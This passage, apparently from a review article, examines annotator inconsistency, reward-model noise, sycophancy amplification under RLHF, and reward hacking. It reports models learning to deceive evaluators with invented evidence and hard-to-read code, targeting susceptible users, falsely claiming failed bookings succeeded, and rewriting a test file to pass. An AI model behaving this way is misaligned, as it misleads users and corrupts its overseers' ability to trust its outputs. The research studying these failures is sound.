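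The researchers read the 44 cases and sorted them by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they couldn't imagine what preference the scores might express. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which the person thought of first. In four cases the annotator had probably misread the task or the answer, as when someone gave 47 points to a chatbot that had only repeated the question. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

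These labels are interpretations, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, and a non-attitude can produce the same scores as a very unstable preference. PRISM participants saw answers from up to four models at the start of a conversation, so the score for a greeting may also have depended on the other answers on the screen. The researchers examined only repeats with inconsistent scores, so we can't tell from the 44 cases how often people were consistent.

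PluriHarms allowed a test of framing because it included three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 17 percent of the paired ratings, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's output while overriding its safety systems, and one person rated the first version 100 and the second 0.

The averages help separate noise from framing. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 percent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes went in both directions and canceled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 80 to 65. Adding annotators would not remove a difference like that, because the wording shifted ratings in the same direction. However, this evidence comes from only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided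 that the prompts in each pair were equivalent. Someone could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more worrying than the other prompt's technical language.

### The 18.6 percent figure

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. They measured inconsistency with a ratio for each annotator and each theme, such as privacy:

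**inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of her ratings**

A ratio near 1 means that a prompt's theme doesn't help predict how an annotator will rate it. The ratios were below 1 on average, so most annotators' ratings had some structure. The researchers split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points. Removing the less consistent half would change the overall average by only about half that gap.

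For the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11 prompts. The published 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150. They give no figure for splitting the annotators at random, which would show how many verdicts flip by chance.

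The ratio can make careful annotators look inconsistent. One PluriHarms prompt asks how a school records grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps about its students. Annotators rated these 28 and 51 on average. An annotator who rates them very differently will have a high variance within the theme, while one who rates everything about student records as dangerous will have a low variance. This could partly explain why inconsistent annotators were more lenient, because people who judge case by case will find some cases harmless.

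Inconsistency varied continuously across annotators in the study, so the problem is not confined to a few bad ones. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a laboratory could not remove the inconsistency by recruiting a different kind of person. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting the labels would improve a reward model.

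### Annotators who didn't notice a swap

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with the alternative. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces. When the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, they noticed only 13 percent of the time. Many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with 50 online workers, who each judged 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

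Participants detected only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The written reasons suggest that undetected swaps had several causes. In 42 cases the reason fitted the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer example. In 69 cases it fitted the original choice, so the participant probably remembered their reasons and didn't read the new page closely. In 71 cases the reason was too vague to match to either answer. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward, so some participants may have noticed swaps without reporting them.

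The 91 percent of missed swaps shows that people monitor their past choices poorly, which is a reason to doubt that they would catch their own mistakes. It is not an error rate for labels, because in real data collection the system records the choice before anyone could swap it, and annotators rarely have to give a reason. Wu did not ask anyone to judge a pair twice.

In the same study, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the participants and the original labelers were equally reliable and erred independently, each group would have picked the better answer about 67 percent of the time. The low agreement could also mean that the two groups wanted different things.

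Preferences can also be unstable when developers replace annotators with language models. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. Some seemed to be checking the statement against the reasons they had written. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5 percent of the time when its first reply included reasons, but 52 percent when the reply contained only its choice. When a user instead argued for the other answer, most of the models usually changed their choice.

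### What swapped labels do to a reward model

In an experiment separate from the one with the 50 participants, Wu randomly reversed a share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset before training reward models on them. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. Reversing 16 percent of the labels halved it for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33 percent halved it for one with 2 billion.

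The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose the true gap between two answers' scores is 1, so 73 percent of labels favor the better answer before any are reversed. If 10 percent of labels are reversed at random, 68 percent favor it and the learned gap is 0.78. If 30 percent are reversed, 59 percent favor it and the learned gap is 0.37. The better answer still scores higher, so the number of correct predictions hardly changes. As with forced choices between tied answers, a lower τ would partly make up for the smaller gaps.

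Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, which leaves them with no information, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. Yet the faulty reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

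When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu infers that unstable judgments on close pairs are especially harmful. This is surprising, because a reversed label contradicts the formula much more strongly on a clear pair than on a close one. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

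### Does the annotator's state matter?

A person's judgments might also depend on how she feels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If annotators share an employer, a schedule and a stream of disturbing material, their preferences might shift in the same direction.

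If a fraction f of judgments comes from people in this state, and the state raises the chance of picking the comforting answer by δ, the share of labels favoring that answer rises by f · δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.12 between two answers that should score the same. Training on that reward multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/τ), which is 1.13 when τ is 1 and 3.3 when τ is 0.1.

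These values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured either in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested the hypothesis on annotators. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they say direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers is limited. Their planned pilot would measure comforting language in three versions of the open model Tülu 3, taken from successive training stages. It would test whether their measures work, but not whether stressed annotators caused any difference. A direct test would need individual annotators' labels over time and a record of what they had been reading.

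### Noise, construction or no preference at all

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve one clearly better answer, and that people probably have stable preferences about those. An annotator asked whether Cyril Ramaphosa or Jacob Zuma is the current president of South Africa can check, and only very misleading wording could change her choice. PRISM and PluriHarms also asked people to give scores on a long scale, and part of the inconsistency may come from uncertainty about what a 60 means. Someone who scores an answer 60 one day and 80 the next may still prefer it to the alternative on both days.

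Inconsistent choices can also carry information. In a random-utility model, an annotator who picks answer A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, with a score gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible, but they object that the same 75 percent can have other causes, and that a single label per pair isn't enough to tell them apart.

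| Source of the labels | If someone repeats the question | If someone rewords or reorders it | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference with random slips | Choices vary, shares stay the same | Shares stay the same | The right order, with a smaller gap for weaker preferences |
| Constructed preference | Choices may repeat | Shares shift | A mixture of the preference and the presentation |
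| No preference | Choices look random or follow a habit | Depends on the habit | Little or nothing, or the habit |

Suppose annotators pick A 80 percent of the time when it appears first and 40 percent when it appears second. If the order is random, A gets 60 percent of the labels and scores 0.41 above B. If A always comes first, it scores 1.39 above B, and if it always comes second, it scores 0.41 below B. Randomizing the order is an easy way to limit this effect, but the developer can't randomize every feature of a prompt's wording. An average over different presentations also may not be what the annotator would endorse after careful thought.

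If annotators with no preference choose at random, their labels teach the reward model to score the two answers equally. Their labels do harm when they fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer. A reward model can also develop a bias that isn't in its labels. Wu's model, trained with half its labels reversed, still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39, although the labels contained no information about length or anything else.

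A more elaborate noise model could give each annotator or question its own reliability, as versions of the rationality coefficient do. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the different causes of apparent noise call for different remedies. A developer should drop or discount non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and keep real disagreements. A reliability estimate alone doesn't show which remedy applies.

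Repeating questions would help to tell them apart. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a job of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Reworded questions would cost more, mainly because they take time to write. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" button, so that annotators without a preference can say so. Judging by published accounts of large-scale training, developers have dropped the decision analysts' practice of confronting people with their own contradictions.

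Consistency checks, however, can miss differences in how annotators interpret a term. If one annotator always took "helpful" to mean informative and another always took it to mean supportive, both would answer repeated questions consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the instructions, which would bring back some of the conversation that decision analysts had with the people they advised.

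## Are sycophancy and reward hacking the problems the early literature warned about?

Psychologists warned that the way someone asks a question can shape the answer. Survey respondents sometimes gave an opinion they didn't hold to please the interviewer. In sycophancy, a person asks the questions and the model tends to endorse the user's view or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The older work helps explain why annotators' labels might favor such answers, but it is much less informative about what happens when developers train a system to score as highly as possible on those labels.

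### What annotators reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

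To look for a cause, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model to the human choices:

**P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )**

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they don't differ, and each α is the weight that annotators seem to give that feature. McFadden valued bus trips in much the same way, by estimating weights for named attributes. The annotator model predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

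Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was preferred, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user raised an answer's chances from 50 percent to about 56 percent at most.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote pairs of answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the correction that explained the error, but they did so less reliably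 as the misconceptions got harder.

As Claude 2 was trained on these rewards with reinforcement learning, it increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. But when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured declined. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations probably contributed too.

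These tests of the preference data did not separate deserved from undeserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction by having a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often annotators preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

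| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public dataset | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. In Anthropic's dataset, which Sharma and colleagues had used, annotators favored agreement less when a moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favored agreement most strongly where it was least deserved. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, showed almost no overall preference for agreement.

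Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that annotators generally like flattery and so teach models to flatter. They add that justified agreement could still teach a model the broader lesson that agreeing earns a reward. They did not train a model on the datasets, so they could not measure how much of the preference a model would learn.

### How training enlarges a small preference

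A weak preference in the data can still become a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how, using the RLHF objective with its penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. For one prompt in which the user states a false belief, let g be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. If training finds the best policy, the share of endorsing answers changes by

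**Cov( g, e^(r/τ) ) / E[ e^(r/τ) ]**

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers, and 1/τ is the strength of optimization. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when endorsing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/τ). When optimization is weak, the change is approximately

**(1/τ) · Cov( g, r ) = (1/τ) · p · (1 − p) · Δ**

Here p is the starting model's rate of endorsement, and Δ is the average reward for endorsing answers minus the average for the others.

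Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30 percent of the time, and every answer endorsing it earns 0.5 more reward than every other answer. With τ = 1, the approximation gives an increase of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, to 40.5 percent. The exact figure is 41.4 percent. With τ = 0.1, the exact figure is 98 percent, but the approximation gives an impossible 135 percent, so it works only for weak optimization.

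The small effects that Sharma and colleagues measured can produce large changes in a model's answers when τ is small. A feature that raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 to 56 percent corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If the answers did not differ in any other way, that gap would raise endorsement from 30 to 35 percent with τ = 1 and from 30 to 83 percent with τ = 0.1. Real answers differ in other ways, and annotators' preference for truthfulness would work against this increase.

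Shapira and colleagues note that a starting model confident of the facts is protected, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Strong optimization weakens this protection. If a model endorses the belief 1 percent of the time and the gap is 0.5, the rate rises only to 1.6 percent with τ = 1, but to 60 percent with τ = 0.1.

They trace the gap to comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. For a single pair, a gap of 0.5 means 62 percent of annotators chose the endorsing answer. With many answers, the gap, Δ, is the average of the log-odds across all such pairs, if annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

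That average can mislead. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 30 percent of the time, using ten equally likely answers, and otherwise gives a single correction. Annotators prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 55 percent of the time. The tenth is offensive, and they prefer it 2 percent of the time. On average, the agreeing answers score 0.21 lower than the correction. Training with τ = 10 lowers agreement to 29.7 percent, but τ = 1 raises it to 32 percent and τ = 0.1 raises it to 74 percent. Agreement rises because a smaller τ means stronger training, which drops the offensive answer and favors the other nine.

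Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score answers that endorse a user's error above answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong suggestion or "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers of each kind. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

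They then drew answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and reduced it on the rest. They had sorted the prompts using a different model's answers, so the sorting and the test did not rely on the same data. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

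Their remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every endorsing answer when the user's belief is false. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents any increase:

**λ = τ · log( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if this is negative**

m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) over endorsing and correcting answers. In the first example λ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of endorsing answers and leaves the rate at 30 percent. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalized one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

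Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a program chose among several answers. To use the penalty, a developer would need to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable detector of agreement. A model trained against an unreliable detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

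They also conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person may share any misconception in the prompt. Arena's large gap on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but its overall gap is smaller than that of Anthropic's dataset, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The release finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27 the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

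The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favor agreeable answers.

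Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores agreeing answers 0.6 lower than corrections, and each of three changes raises the score of agreeing answers by 0.25. Agreeing answers then score 0.35 lower than corrections after one change, 0.10 lower after two, and 0.15 higher after all three. Training favors agreement only when all three changes are combined, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

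The tests before release also relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model, and the results were favorable. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. If users reward flattery, a test based on their ratings will favor the flattery that training produced.

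This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own product, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping the model, whereas the later account calls them an additional signal in this update. Outsiders can't use either account to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

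### Approval for wrong answers

People can often recognize flattery, but some answers win approval because people can't tell they are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this in two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

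For the reading task, one reward model learned from votes on Arena and another from people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points with the first and 6.0 with the second. Approval of programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

Evaluators became worse at spotting errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of the wrong answers rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the Arena reward and from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the second reward. For programs, approval rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. With the second reward, evaluators of the reading task were mistaken 58.5 percent of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

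Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while a clearer program from the untrained model, with a mistake that was easier to find, passed 58.3 percent.

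The researchers also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The study used 45 evaluators working under time limits, so it can't establish how often this happens with larger models or unhurried experts, but it has the advantage over simulations that real people were misled.

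Users' ratings add a further danger, because a model can learn about the person rating it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

In one setting, a user who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, asked a chatbot for advice. When only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It identified them from details in the conversation, such as a description of the user as easily convinced. The result was the same in a version without that cue.

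The amplification formula helps explain this selectivity because it applies separately to each prompt. If a prompt shows that the user rewards encouragement, the reward gap is positive for that prompt and negative for most others, so the model can learn to behave in opposite ways with different users. Even if it encouraged every susceptible user, only 2 percent of conversations would contain the harmful behavior. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which did not include those users, showed no difference from the original model.

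Safeguards sometimes made the behavior harder to detect. In another setting, an assistant's attempts to book trips always failed, and it learned to claim they had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of traveling. Even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to stop the harmful advice.

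Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and simulated all users with language models, so their results show what training can produce but don't measure how often it does so. They note that paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

Later work has found that models also adapt to users without being trained on their feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing an invented user, followed by a message from that user designed to invite undeserved agreement. The description raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different user had little effect.

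### When a system can change what people want

In the cases so far, the user's values stayed fixed while the model learned to exploit them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers systems that can also change those values. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The paper replaces it with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ represents what the person values at the time. The same event can then be good under one θ and bad under another, and the system's actions can affect which θ comes next.

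Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person values an evening with a novel at 5 and an evening of short videos at 3. After a month of recommended videos, she values the novel at 2 and the videos at 8. The recommendations made her month worse by her original values and better by her new ones. A system judged by her values on each evening would gain by changing her tastes, since 8 is more than 5. If it were judged only by her original values, it would have no reason to introduce her to opera, even if she would come to love it. If it were forbidden to influence her at all, it could hardly recommend anything.

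"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" shows that existing alignment techniques may reward questionable influence when people's values can change. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

One experiment by Williams and colleagues comes close to this problem. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and then gave the chatbot better ratings. Through training, the chatbot learned to encourage users to try it and to leave out the risks. The researchers acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

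Ordinary RLHF limits a model's influence on its raters because annotators label the data before the policy trains against the reward model. A developer who repeatedly retrains on ratings from the same users removes that limit, since the model's earlier answers may have shaped their later ratings.

### Which part did the early literature foresee?

The early literature clearly warned that the person asking could shape the values she was trying to measure. But the influence it described came from the wording of the questions or the interviewer's manner, neither of which gets better with practice at drawing out a particular answer. A language model does get better at this as it trains on thousands of judgments.

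The student who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other comes closer to these problems, since a trader could have profited from her inconsistency. But the trader would have had to find the inconsistency first, and he couldn't have made a bad bet look better. A language model can search through many possible answers for one that people will misjudge.

Decision analysts optimized against elicited values, as the prenatal-testing program did when it recommended a plan. This becomes more dangerous as the number of options grows. Suppose each option's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of two options is on average 0.4 above the mean in quality and has an error of 0.4 in its favor. For the best-scoring of 1,000 options, both figures are 2.3. An analyst comparing a few treatments might never notice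 the gap between apparent and true value, but a language model chooses among an enormous number of texts, so the gap can be much larger.

In this example, quality still rises with the number of options, but studies of reward over-optimization found worse results. Training a policy harder against an imperfect reward model can reduce its true performance, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary of 2022 work by Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also measured how this effect scales. Rafailov and colleagues later found related problems in methods such as DPO.

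This idea descends from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy targets in the 1970s. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why people's approval became less accurate after training. They also cite a 2019 essay by Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari games, which raised the worry that RLHF might deceive people into believing they are in control.

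Other papers also trace the danger to writing about AI. Sharma and colleagues credit a 2021 blog post by Ajeya Cotra and a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues with the hypothesis that flaws in human judgment drive sycophancy. Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work on systems that tamper with their own feedback, as well as research on recommender systems that influence their users. Shapira and colleagues cite Thurstone, Luce and McFadden, but for the choice model rather than the danger. Sycophancy research therefore acknowledges the early literature as the source of the choice model, but its theory of how that model can be exploited came mostly from elsewhere.

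The early literature identified a weakness but did not describe the system that would exploit it. Its advice still applies to collecting labels, since better questions could reduce the reward gap at its source. Even then, training would still push the model to exploit any errors that remained in the reward.

### Cheating an automatic check

Reward hacking also happens when no person expresses a preference. Wen and colleagues list two early cases. In 2016, a program trained to play a boat game circled in place, repeatedly hitting the same target for points. In 2017, a summarizer trained to maximize word overlap with reference summaries produced text that people could barely read. The Countdown model that passed its tests by rewriting the test file is another example.

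Neither Bradley and Terry's formula nor Slovic's account of constructed preferences can explain any of these failures, because there is no chooser whose preferences could be unstable. Shapira and colleagues call a reward that favors wrong answers in such settings a specification failure, meaning the developer's check does not measure what it should. Developers can fix it by writing a better check or keeping the test file out of the model's reach, but neither would help when annotators share a user's misconception.

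The amplification formula applies to both sycophancy and reward hacking because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. If answers that cheat score higher than honest ones, training makes cheating more common, just as it does with flattery.

Some training methods fall between the two kinds. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward was an automatic check that a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The researchers designed the check to imitate human evaluators, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study. They later found that it had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. The model learned to fool people by training on an automatic check because the check relied on simple tests, as the people did.

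Rubrics applied by a language model create a similar mixture. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that written rules can introduce the same bias. They asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social-harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

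They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 such rubrics and on 20 opposite ones. After 1,000 steps, undeserved agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the first set and 36.9 percent with the second, compared with 37.9 percent for a neutral judge. The gap between the two sets grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points after ten steps to nearly 3. The researchers had picked these qualities because they were likely to encourage agreement. When they chose 20 at random, the rubrics sometimes produced more undeserved agreement than their opposites and sometimes less.
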